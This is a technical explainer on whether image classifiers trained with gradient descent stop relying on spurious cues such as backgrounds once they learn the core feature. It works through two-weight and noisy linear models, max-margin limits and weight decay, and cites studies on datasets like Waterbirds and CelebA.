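# Do neural networks stop relying on a spurious cue once they have learned the core feature?

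## What it means for a network to stop relying on a cue

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns a score for each possible label. The scores depend on the network's weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts in small steps until the scores match the labels of the training photographs. Training does not specify which property of a photograph the network should use. When two properties predict the label, the network can use either or both, and its accuracy on similar photographs may be much the same in each case. The difference shows on photographs where only one of the properties still predicts the label.

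Suppose a network is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The bird's body is the core feature, the property that determines the label in training and in every test setting considered. The background is a spurious cue, which matches the label in most training examples but may not do so at test time. The agreement rate, ρ, is the share of training examples in which the cue matches the label, here 0.95. A rate of 0.5 would mean no correlation, and a rate of 1 would mean that the cue always matches the label. Examples in which the cue and label match, such as a gull over the sea, are called majority examples, and the rest, such as a gull in a forest, are called minority examples.

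Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built such a dataset, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto ocean, lake or forest scenes. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, but in its test set each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which the label is blond or dark hair and the cue is gender; only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. Both datasets are still in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on them and on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. The standard version therefore contains some labelling errors, so the bird does not always determine the label.

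### Training, loss and margin

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), uses gradient descent to minimise the average cross-entropy loss over the training examples, with no correction for the cue. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

With two labels the network's output can be a single number, positive for "waterbird" and negative for "landbird". The margin m of an example is that number with its sign arranged so that positive means correct: a landbird with output −3 has margin 3. The cross-entropy loss on the example is then

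log(1 + exp(−m)),

which falls towards zero as the margin grows and never gets there. Many training recipes add weight decay, a penalty or update rule that continually shrinks all the weights towards zero. The coefficient λ sets its strength.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on the cue because minority examples are rare. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and cue. Sagawa and colleagues used standard training on ResNet-50, a common image network. On Waterbirds, it reached 100% training accuracy and 97.3% average test accuracy, but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the average was 94.8% and the worst group 41.1%. Both averages are high because they weight each group by its share of the training data.

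We can treat the network's output as the sum of an amount a from the bird and an amount b from the background. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) use this idealisation in their theory in *Complexity Matters*. A majority example has margin a + b because both parts favour the correct class, and a minority example has margin a − b. If a = 3 and b = 1.5, the margins are 4.5 and 1.5. The network then classifies every example correctly, including gulls in forests, but the background still supplies a third of the majority margin.

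### Decodable, weighted, used

Someone who wants to know whether the bird classifier has dropped the background can look in three places, and the answers need not agree.

A cue such as a photograph's background is decodable if a simple classifier, called a probe, can recover it from the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce for that photograph. Decodability is weak evidence that the network relies on the cue. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained probes on untrained image networks and found that colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer. After they trained the networks to recognise one property, the irrelevant properties became harder to decode but could still be decoded above chance. A probe that finds the background in a trained bird classifier may therefore be detecting information that was there before training.

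A probe can find information that the rest of the network doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of a network that adds three numbers i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds k, and a third holds the complete sum. A probe recovers k perfectly from the second unit, but changing that unit cannot affect the output because the output weights on the first two units are zero.

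A network can also use information that a probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts objects in an image. They copied activations from one image's run into another's and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the last layers, probes read the count from the image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but copying did change the prediction. So a probe's failure to detect the background does not prove that the network has stopped using it.

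The final layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A cue can be decodable from the activations even when its weights in this layer are close to zero. Last-layer retraining, a repair method, refits only these weights and freezes the rest of the network. A non-zero weight doesn't prove that the network uses the cue either, because two neurons that both respond to water can have weights of opposite sign and cancel each other out.

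The third and most direct test is to change the cue, keep everything else fixed, and measure how much the output changes. That change is reliance in the strict sense, and this is the test that matters for behaviour. In the example above, replacing the sea behind the gull with forest lowers the margin from 4.5 to 1.5. Qiu and colleagues separate reliance from decodability by measuring each feature twice on data where cue and label are uncorrelated. They measure how well the network's own decisions track the feature, and how well they track it after the final layer is refitted to predict that feature.

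There is still room for disagreement here, because an output can move without crossing zero. The gull keeps its correct label at margin 1.5, so the network follows the bird according to any test that counts only decisions. Such tests include cue-conflict tests, which use inputs where the two features point to different labels, and worst-group accuracy, which would be 100%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) takes high worst-group accuracy as a sign of less reliance on the cue, which is reasonable as a rough guide but misses any reliance too small to flip a label. Low worst-group accuracy is ambiguous too. The ResNet-50 with 60.0% on its worst test group had classified that group's training images perfectly, but the way it fitted them did not carry over to new photographs. With so few examples, that could reflect poor learning of the birds as well as reliance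 on the background.

### Three possible outcomes

Relative reliance is the cue's contribution to the output divided by the core feature's contribution, or b/a in the notation above. Once the network has learned the core feature, training can continue in one of three ways.

- In slow decay, relative reliance keeps falling but stays above zero at any training length that anyone could run.
- In persistence, the cue's weights settle at a non-zero value and stop changing. Where all the weights keep growing together, the equivalent sign is that relative reliance levels off above zero.
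- In replacement, the cue's contribution disappears, and changing the background no longer changes the output. The background may still be decodable.

A single training run can show both slow decay and persistence, because slow decay refers to a ratio and persistence usually refers to weights. Suppose the background's contribution stays at 1.5 while the bird's grows from 3 to 10. The cue's weights have not changed, so anyone inspecting them would conclude that the network has forgotten nothing, but relative reliance has dropped from 0.5 to 0.15. Conversely, if weight decay halves both contributions, the cue becomes weaker in absolute terms but relative reliance stays the same. In this two-part classifier, the decisions depend only on the ratio, since halving every score leaves every sign unchanged. A report that "the cue's weight fell" is therefore little evidence of reduced reliance unless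 we also know how the core weight changed over the same period.

### Why the answer is not obvious

There is good reason to expect a network to replace the cue with the core feature. If the bird determines the label, the background adds no information about the label once the bird is known. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state this formally: given the core feature, the label is independent of the cue, so the best possible predictor on the training distribution ignores the cue and is also the best at test time. A classifier that uses only the bird can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

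Other settings lack this property. In the synthetic data of *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), the core feature predicts the label only 90% of the time, so even an ideal classifier relies partly on the cue when the two are correlated. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues therefore measure a network's bias as its reliance on the cue minus that of the ideal classifier. An ideal bird classifier would not rely on the cue at all, labelling errors aside, so any reliance that remains needs another explanation.

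Part of the explanation is that cross-entropy loss is still positive when a network classifies every training example correctly. Training continues to lower this loss, and at any finite margin the cue can help lower it. The table applies the loss formula to four versions of the two-part classifier at ρ = 0.95, none of which makes any training errors.

| Bird's contribution | Background's contribution | Majority margin | Minority margin | Average loss | Relative reliance |
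|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.049 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.021 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.000045 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 0.000020 | 0.15 |

With the bird's contribution held at 3, using the background cuts the average loss by more than half, because it raises the margin on 95% of the examples and lowers it on 5%. Qiu and colleagues make the general point that the cue contribution that minimises the loss is above zero as long as the core feature's contribution is finite. Training approaches the ideal classifier that ignores the background but does not reach it.

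Training does not force the network to drop the cue, because the majority and minority examples have nearly opposite total effects on the background's weight. The gradient of one example's loss with respect to the output has size 1/(1 + exp(m)), where m is the example's margin. This is 0.18 for a minority example at margin 1.5 and 0.011 for a majority example at margin 4.5. Each gull in a forest therefore lowers the background's weight about 17 times as strongly as each gull at sea raises it, but there are 19 majority examples for every minority one.

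Both pressures also fade as training goes on, because gradients shrink once the network classifies every training example correctly with a large margin. This is called loss saturation. At a margin of 10, the pull is down to 0.000045. In the table, using the background lowers the loss by 0.028 when the bird's contribution is 3, but by only about 0.000026 when it is 10. The gradient that could remove the cue becomes tiny as well, so a very low loss is poor evidence that the network has stopped relying on it. Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier at ρ = 0.9 until its loss was around one billionth, and it still scored below 40% on test data where the cue usually pointed the wrong way.

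Weight decay keeps shrinking every weight in proportion to its size, however small the loss has become. This could remove a cue that no longer does much to reduce the loss. But weight decay also shrinks the core weights, which keeps the bird's contribution finite, so some use of the background still lowers the loss. It is hard to tell by argument alone which effect is stronger.

All of this assumes that the network has learned the cue, which it usually has, because easy cues tend to be learned first. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observed this on coloured handwritten digits, where the network learned the colour rapidly and the digit became dominant only later. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of it for a small network with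 a simple cue and a harder core feature. Qiu and colleagues, however, found cases where the network learned the two side by side. A cue can be easier to learn simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues showed an image network two coloured objects and found that it favoured the larger one even when the smaller predicted the label better. In a bird photograph, the background usually takes up more of the image than the bird, so by the time the network has learned much about birds, its output probably already depends on the water.

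## A two-weight classifier: the cue's share shrinks with the logarithm of training time

A classifier with only two weights is small enough to solve by hand, and it already shows how a cue can lose influence while its weight stays where it is. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The first input is the core feature and always equals y. The second is the cue, which equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise. The classifier multiplies the core input by a weight c and the cue by a weight s, and adds the two products. A majority example then has margin c + s and a minority example has margin c − s, so the expected cross-entropy loss (ln is the natural logarithm) is

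L(c, s) = ρ · ln(1 + e^(−(c+s))) + (1 − ρ) · ln(1 + e^(−(c−s))).

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, use this task as the simplest in a family they call easy to learn. Earlier explanations of why classifiers use spurious cues mostly assumed that the core feature was noisy or needed a more complicated decision boundary than the cue. Neither is true here, because the core feature always matches the label and the classifier needs only one weight to use it.

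### The best cue weight for a given core weight

Suppose we hold c fixed and ask which s gives the lowest loss. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

ρ / (1 + e^(c+s)) = (1 − ρ) / (1 + e^(c−s)).

The left side is the total upward pull of the majority examples on the cue weight, and the right side is the total downward pull of the minority examples. At c = 0, the solution is s = ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), which is 2.94 for ρ = 0.95. This is the log-odds that the cue is right, which is the correct output for a classifier whose only input is the cue.

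As c grows, both exponentials become much larger than 1 and the condition simplifies to e^(2s) = ρ/(1 − ρ). The best cue weight is then half the log-odds of ρ, which is 1.47 at ρ = 0.95. For the same ρ, the best cue weight is 2.17 when c = 1, 1.75 when c = 2, 1.57 when c = 3 and 1.49 when c = 5, and it never goes below 1.47.

The best value of s halves as c grows because no example's pull can exceed 1. When c = 0, the minority examples' pull is close to 1, so s must be large for them to balance the majority. When c is large, every example is classified correctly, and a minority example pulls e^(2s) times as hard as a majority one. With 19 majority examples for each minority one, the two sides balance when e^(2s) = 19.

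So learning the core feature does reduce the best cue weight, by half at most.

### The path that gradient descent takes

Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and changes them together. To follow the path, let t be the number of steps times the learning rate, and assume the steps are small. The equations become simple if we track the two margins, M = c + s for the majority and m = c − s for the minority, instead of the weights:

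dM/dt = 2ρ / (1 + e^M), dm/dt = 2(1 − ρ) / (1 + e^m).

Neither equation contains the other margin. Each group's margin grows as if the other group did not exist, at a speed proportional to the group's share of the data. Integrating from zero gives the exact path, which Nagarajan and colleagues also derive:

M + e^M = 2ρt + 1, m + e^m = 2(1 − ρ)t + 1.

After long training the exponentials dominate, so M is close to ln(2ρt) and m is close to ln(2(1 − ρ)t). The core weight is half their sum and the cue weight is half their difference:

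c ≈ ln(2√(ρ(1 − ρ)) · t), s ≈ ½ ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

Time cancels out of the second expression, so the cue weight settles at 1.47 while the core weight keeps growing with the logarithm of t. The table gives values calculated from the exact equations at ρ = 0.95.

| Training time t | Core weight c | Cue weight s | Relative reliance s/c | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
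| 10 | 1.64 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.079 |
| 100 | 3.70 | 1.52 | 0.41 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.06 | 1.49 | 0.246 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.176 | 0.00010 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.113 | 0.0000010 |

The only unlearning is a 3% drop in the cue weight after it peaks at about 1.52 near t = 100. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, the loss falls a thousandfold and relative reliance roughly halves, entirely because c grows. Relative reliance would not halve again, from 0.113, until about t = 4 × 10^11, and would not reach 0.01 until about t = 2 × 10^64.

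If the cue input is much larger than the core input, gradient descent fits the cue almost at once, and the cue's contribution to the output then stays close to the best value for the current c. This contribution starts near 2.94 and falls towards 1.47 as the core weight grows. The classifier gets every minority example wrong until c reaches about 1.8, then classifies them all correctly. Someone watching accuracy would see a cue phase followed by a core phase and might conclude that the core feature had replaced the cue, even though half of the cue's original contribution would remain.

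When the inputs are of equal size, accuracy does not reveal the classifier's reliance on the cue. The minority margin m is positive from the first step, so the classifier is right on both groups throughout training, and it would still be right on test data where the cue was always wrong. The reliance can cause errors only if the cue is larger at test time than it was in training. A wrong cue flips the decision when its size exceeds c/s times its training size, and c/s is about 4 at t = 1,000 and about 9 at t = 1,000,000.

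### Why the cue weight freezes

The cue weight stays in place partly because the opposing pulls on it nearly balance. At t = 1,000, the majority examples pull it up with a total strength of 0.000501 and the minority examples pull it down with 0.000513. Both groups pull the core weight c up, so it keeps growing.

The other is loss saturation, and we can measure its effect by changing the data partway through training. Suppose training runs at ρ = 0.95 until t = 1,000 and then switches to balanced data (ρ = 0.5), which pushes the cue weight towards zero. Another 1,000 units of training lower s from 1.49 to 0.49. If the switch comes at t = 1,000,000 instead, the same 1,000 units lower s only from 1.472 to 1.468. Reaching 0.49 then takes roughly another million units, so in both cases the correction takes about as long as the biased training before it.

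### Statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect statistical skew. The cue agrees with the label more often than not, so gradient descent makes the classifier rely on it, and this reliance lasts for a very long time. They trained the two-weight classifier on 2,048 examples in batches of 32, with a learning rate of 0.001, and plotted the cue weight's share of the total weight norm, s/√(c² + s²). For each value of ρ, the share appeared to stagnate even after long training, and the level was higher for larger ρ.

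The curves look flat because s/c falls slowly along the exact path. Going from t = 1,000 to t = 2,000 lowers it only from 0.246 to 0.219. With their learning rate and batch size, reaching t = 1,000 takes a million steps, or about 15,600 passes through the data. The path also reproduces the ordering. At t = 1,000, direct calculation gives s/c of about 0.03 for ρ = 0.6, 0.08 for ρ = 0.75, 0.25 for ρ = 0.95 and 0.45 for ρ = 0.99.

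Their Theorem 2 extends the result to core features with many dimensions. It assumes exponential loss, e^(−margin), which behaves like cross-entropy once margins are large. It also assumes very small steps from a zero start, and core features with the same distribution in the majority and minority groups. Up to constant factors, relative reliance then lies between

ln[(1 + ρ) / (1 + √(ρ(1 − ρ)))] / ln t and ln[ρ / (1 − ρ)] / ln t.

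Both bounds shrink as 1/ln t for any ρ between 0.5 and 1, and ρ changes only the factor in front. Both factors are zero at ρ = 0.5 and rise with ρ. At ρ = 0.95 they are 0.47 and 2.94, and the exact factor in the two-weight case, 1.47, is between them. As ρ approaches 1, the upper factor grows without limit while the lower one approaches ln 2, about 0.69, so the bounds are loose when the cue is almost always right.

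Nagarajan and colleagues explain the effect through the first few updates. At the start every example has the same loss and equal influence on the update, so the cue weight moves in proportion to ρ − (1 − ρ) = 2ρ − 1. They say later gradients may eventually remove what the classifier has absorbed, but need an exponentially long time to do it. This overstates what later gradients do in the two-weight case. Under exponential loss, their own solution has the cue weight s rising throughout training towards ½ ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), so longer training reduces only the cue's share of the classifier.

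They also looked for statistical skew in neural networks, where its effect is hard to separate from other causes, so they isolated it by duplicating examples. In the control dataset, every image appeared equally often with each value of an added cue. For the skewed dataset, they added copies of the majority examples until these outnumbered the minority 10 to 1. Copies contain nothing new to fit, so any extra reliance on the cue must come from the proportions alone. They ran one test on handwritten digits with an extra image channel that was entirely on or entirely off, and another on small photographs with a coloured line drawn through them. In both tests, networks trained on the skewed data lost more accuracy than those trained on the control data when the researchers changed the cue's strength or its correlation with the label.

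This is good evidence that proportions matter outside the linear case, but they don't account for everything. On the photographs, even the control network was not fully robust to changes in the line, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspect causes specific to how neural networks learn representations.

In a test on tabular data, which comes closer to the theory, a linear classifier was trained to predict obesity level from 500 records, with duplicates used to make public transport use agree with the label in 75% or 85% of them. After 10,000 passes, or about t = 1,600 in the units above, the transport weight's share was still moving slowly towards a final value near zero, and more slowly in the 85% case.

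### The same slow limit in larger linear classifiers

The two-weight result is a special case of a theorem about linear classifiers in general. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, considered any dataset that a linear classifier can fit without errors. They proved that gradient descent on cross-entropy loss produces weights of the form

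w(t) = ŵ · ln t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the max-margin solution, the smallest-norm weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. For almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded. Ji and Telgarsky proved convergence to the same direction in parallel work, *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (2018).

In the two-weight case, the max-margin solution minimizes c² + s² subject to c + s ≥ 1 and c − s ≥ 1. This gives c = 1 and s = 0, so the solution ignores the cue at every ρ below 1. The growing term ŵ · ln t therefore contributes only to the core weight, and the frozen cue weight is part of the remainder. Soudry and colleagues also give a formula for the remainder's limit when the examples with the smallest margin span the data, as they do here. For this dataset, the formula gives a limiting cue weight of ½ ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

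The direction of the weights converges at a rate of 1/ln t, while the loss falls as 1/t. Soudry and colleagues conclude that the loss may have to become exponentially small before the classifier is close to its limit. They saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on small photographs. Between passes 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while the norm of the last layer grew only from 20.3 to 27.5. Validation error improved slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, although validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. Stopping when validation loss began to rise would have left a smaller norm, which in the two-weight model means more relative reliance on the cue.

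Dividing each gradient by its own length keeps the steps the same size however low the loss gets, which helps show how much of this slowness comes from shrinking gradients. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports much faster convergence with these normalised steps in logistic regression and in linear networks of up to three layers. *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023) cites proofs that the gap to the maximum margin shrinks at a rate of 1/ln t under ordinary gradient descent and 1/t under a normalised version. In the two-weight case, normalised steps follow the same curve through c and s as ordinary gradient descent, but at constant speed. After 1,000 units of time, s/c would be about 0.0015 instead of 0.246, although the cue weight would still be 1.47.

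The theorem also relates to research on importance weighting, which makes some training examples count more than others. In the two-weight model, the agreement rate ρ and 1 − ρ are the weights on two kinds of example. The max-margin solution doesn't depend on these weights, so their influence on the classifier's direction should fade with training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) similarly found that importance weights had surprisingly little effect in networks that could separate the training data, even with 5% of the labels flipped. In the two-weight model, reweighting the minority examples from the start would set the effective ρ to 0.5 and keep s at zero, as Nagarajan and colleagues point out when they suggest oversampling. Reweighting late in training would have less effect because the gradients would already have saturated.

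### Weight decay stops the decline early

In this model relative reliance falls only because c grows, so anything that stops c from growing also stops the fall. Weight decay does that. Adding the penalty (λ/2)(c² + s²) to the loss gives training a finite resting point, and the two margins again separate:

λM(1 + e^M) = 2ρ, λm(1 + e^m) = 2(1 − ρ).

Solving these at ρ = 0.95 gives the values below. The last column comes from training without weight decay, stopped at t = 1/λ.

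| Weight decay λ | Core weight c | Cue weight s | Relative reliance s/c | s/c without decay at t = 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.57 | 1.22 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 2.75 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Stronger weight decay lowers the cue weight s, but it lowers the core weight c by a larger factor, so relative reliance on the cue, s/c, rises. Decay of strength λ has about the same effect as stopping training at t = 1/λ. When λ is very large, both weights are near zero and every example contributes equally to the gradient, as at the start of training, so s/c tends to 2ρ − 1, which is 0.9 here.

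This conflicts with a recommendation by Nagarajan and colleagues, who suggest weight decay as a remedy for statistical skew, saying that it greatly speeds up convergence to the max-margin solution. The max-margin solution is the limit only as the penalty λ goes to zero, and Soudry and colleagues note that a fixed positive λ generally leads somewhere else. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) proves that if the norm is capped instead of penalized, the best classifier within the cap approaches the max-margin direction as the cap rises. Gradually reducing λ during training would fit the recommendation better than keeping it fixed, but λ would have to become extremely small, about 7 × 10^−15 for s/c to settle at 0.05.

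*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) makes the same connection for importance weights, which keep their influence on the result when strong regularisation or early stopping prevents the weight norm from growing indefinitely. In experiments from *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), an L2 penalty, the kind used here, restored some of the effect of importance weights when the data were two classes of small photographs. On linearly separable data, it made little difference to the decision boundary after 10,000 passes. A weak penalty would also make little difference in the two-weight model. At λ = 0.000001, s/c settles at 0.127, compared with 0.113 at t = 1,000,000 without a penalty.

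People usually choose λ by performance on data that resemble the training set, and there is some evidence that this can increase the model's reliance on the cue. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression with a squared penalty on the weights and proves that the λ with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where increasing λ increases what the model learns from the cue. The paper uses a different loss function and inputs with many dimensions, so the numbers above do not apply to its setting, but the direction of the effect is the same.

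### What two weights leave out

The calculation uses the true value of ρ, but a real training set is only a finite sample. With ρ = 0.95, a training set of 20 examples has a 36% chance of containing no minority examples. In that case, the two inputs are identical in every example, so their weights grow equally and s/c stays at 1 however long training lasts.

The two-weight classifier also receives the core feature as a ready-made input, whereas a neural network has to learn it, and the cue can interfere with that learning. In the network that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed, a large cue component in a neuron weakens the gradient that would grow the neuron's core component. Unlike in the two-weight classifier, the majority and minority margins in that network don't evolve separately.

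Finally, real inputs contain much that is unrelated to either feature. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) adds noise inputs to a core input and a cue and tracks all three sets of coefficients as the training set grows. With 0.8 noise inputs per example, logistic regression matched the exact solution that uses only the core input, provided the inputs were first whitened, meaning transformed to be uncorrelated and equal in scale. Without such a correction, a classifier can fit the minority examples by using the noise inputs to memorise them individually. The max-margin solution can then use the cue, a problem that Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew, and unlimited training would no longer bring relative reliance to zero.

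## A linear classifier that can memorise exceptions: the cue is never unlearned

Puli and colleagues built a dataset with noise inputs that a linear classifier can use to memorise the minority examples. Each example is a list of d numbers,

x = (B·z, y, δ),

where y is the label and also the core input, and z is the cue, which equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise. The rest, δ, is noise: d − 2 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, fresh for each example. In a photograph, the noise would correspond to details such as the arrangement of twigs, which say nothing about the bird but could identify that particular picture. They set d = 300, ρ = 0.9 and B = 10, so the cue is ten times as large as the core input. With 1,000 training examples, about 100 are minority examples. The test set reverses the correlation to ρ = 0.1.

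After 50,000 passes through the data, a linear classifier had a training loss of about 10^−9 and classified every training example correctly, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It correctly classified about 90% of the test examples in which the cue agreed with the label and about 30% of those in which it did not.

The training loss was close to zero on the minority examples too, even though the cue favours the wrong label there. The noise inputs must have outweighed the cue. If the core input had outweighed it, the same would have happened on new minority examples, and accuracy on them would have been at least 50%. Training can find noise weights that happen to give the right answer on 100 particular examples, but on new examples those weights add a random number to the classifier's output.

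We can also estimate from the two test accuracies how much the core and the cue each contribute. Let c be the core weight and s the cue weight, so the core contributes c and the cue contributes Bs. On a new example, the noise contribution is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation σ equal to the length of the noise-weight vector. The 90% accuracy implies that c + Bs is about 1.28σ, and the 30% accuracy implies that c − Bs is about −0.52σ. The classifier has therefore learned the core feature, which contributes about 0.38σ, but the cue contributes more, about 0.90σ, a relative reliance of about 2.4.

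### Why memorising can cost less than using the core feature

Gradient descent moves towards the max-margin solution, so we can find the limit by comparing the norms of weight vectors that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

A classifier that uses only the core input needs c = 1, so its squared norm is 1.

A classifier that uses the cue and the noise can do it as follows, with k minority examples:

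1. Set the cue weight to 1/B. The cue then contributes 1 to every majority margin, at a cost of only 1/B², or 0.01, in squared norm.
2. The cue contributes −1 to each minority margin, so the noise must contribute 2 there.
3. Build the noise weights by adding up the minority examples' own noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, and scaling the sum by 2/d. A noise vector has a squared length of about d, so each minority example receives about 2 from its own term.
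4. The squared norm of these noise weights is about (2/d)² · k · d = 4k/d.

The total is K = 1/B² + 4k/d. If there are many noise inputs and few minority examples, K is far below 1.

The noise weights also shift the majority margins, but only by random amounts with a standard deviation of about 2√(k/d). The contribution to a memorised example grows in proportion to d, while the disturbance to the others grows as √d. With enough noise inputs, the classifier can therefore fit the minority with little effect on the majority margins.

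The max-margin solution mixes the two strategies. If the core contributes c and the cue 1 − c, the noise must supply 2(1 − c) to each minority example, and the squared norm is c² + (1 − c)²K. This is smallest at c = K/(1 + K), where relative reliance is 1/K. With k = 10, d = 1,000 and B = 10, the cue would contribute 20 times as much as the core. This estimate ignores the disturbance to majority examples, so it is accurate only when d is much larger than k.

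Puli and colleagues prove a rigorous version as their Theorem 1. For n training examples, there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that the max-margin solution has Bs > c with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), provided that

- n > N₀ and 0 < k < n/10,
- d ≥ C₁ · k · ln(3n),
- B > C₂ · √(d/k).

The proof sets a lower limit on the norm of any classifier with c ≥ Bs, then constructs a cue-and-noise classifier with a smaller norm. Such a classifier therefore gets new minority examples right at most half the time. When the conditions hold, more training cannot remove the reliance on the cue, because training approaches a solution that depends on it.

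Earlier explanations often relied on overparameterisation, meaning that the model has more parameters than training examples, but Theorem 1 doesn't require it. There must be far more noise inputs (d) than minority examples (k), but there can be fewer noise inputs than training examples (n). A corollary covers d = τn for any τ below 1, as long as k is also less than τn/(C₁ ln(3n)).

### Does the theorem explain the experiment?

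The proof's formulas give a constant C₁ of about 5.6 million, so the corollary as proved applies only to training sets of more than 100 million examples with almost no minority examples. Proof constants are often far from tight, and the estimate above suggests that the cue can dominate once d exceeds roughly 4k. But the experiment, with d = 300 and k of about 100, doesn't meet even that looser condition.

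For Gaussian noise, we can calculate this more exactly. For each example, let q be the part of the required margin that the core and cue do not supply, and let g be a standard normal variable. In a large sample, noise weights of length σ can supply every q if the average of (q/σ + g)², with negative values of q/σ + g set to zero, is at most (d − 2)/n. Minimising the norm under this condition gives the table below. The d = 800 row matches a run in which Puli and colleagues added weight decay with a coefficient of 10^−8.

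| Inputs d | Core contribution | Cue contribution | Length of noise weights | Test accuracy of max-margin solution | Measured test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | nearly 100% | below 40%, no weight decay |
| 800 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 51% | about 50%, weak weight decay |

At d = 800, the calculation agrees with the measurement, and the cue outweighs the core feature in the limit. This is good evidence for the max-margin account. At d = 300, the limiting classifier relies almost entirely on the core feature, so the classifier with 40% accuracy was still far from the limit, even with a loss of 10^−9. Its failure looks more like the slow convergence of the two-weight classifier than permanent reliance on the cue.

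The choice of optimiser may have made this worse. Under plain gradient descent, the loss falls roughly in proportion to one over training time, so reaching 10^−9 in 50,000 full-batch steps would take a learning rate of about 20,000. Puli and colleagues therefore probably used an adaptive optimiser, as they did in the runs with weight decay. Such optimisers change every weight by a similar amount at each step, which helps 298 noise weights get ahead of a single core weight.

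Weight decay coefficients below 10^−8 made little difference, and larger ones gave worse test accuracy than no decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on the weight norm favours the cue because the cue's input is so large that a small weight is enough.

### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues had already given a more general form of this argument, which does not need separate noise inputs. It starts from the observation that, on real images, the norm of the max-margin classifier grows with the number of training examples. They tested this on handwritten digits, passing them through a layer of random weights to give each image enough features for a linear classifier to separate digits 0–4 from 5–9, and found a similar result with small colour photographs. They do not prove why the norm grows, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples.

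Let w_all be the smallest-norm weights on the core features that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and let w_min be the same for the minority examples alone. The minority is much smaller than the full dataset, so w_min has a much smaller norm. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap geometric skew. A classifier can fit every example with w_all, or it can use the cue for the majority and add weights close to w_min for the minority. If the gap is large enough, the classifier that uses the cue has a smaller norm.

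Their Theorem 1 puts bounds on the result. With κ = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and a cue input of +1 or −1, the cue weight s in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√κ ≤ s ≤ 1/κ − 1.

The full theorem adds small correction terms to this informal version and requires the cue or the norm of w_all to be large enough for the cue to be worth using. It also assumes that the core features determine the label and are independent of the cue within each class.

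At κ = 0.04, the lower bound is 0.6. As the minority disappears, κ approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing a cue with weight 1 lowers a margin by 2, which is enough to flip an example whose margin was 1. When κ is above 0.25, the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative. At κ = 0.9, the upper bound is 0.11, so the cue has little influence. Nagarajan and colleagues present the bounds as a guide to how the skew works, not as precise estimates.

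The two-weight classifier is the case κ = 1. One core weight fits the minority as easily as the majority, so the upper bound and the limiting cue weight are both zero.

To test the prediction, they added a two-valued cue to the digit features and varied ρ from 0.5 to 1. On test data where the cue was always wrong, the max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as ρ rose. Because they tested the max-margin classifier itself, slow convergence can't explain the result, and the classifier would still rely on the cue after unlimited training.

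### Larger models and reweighted examples

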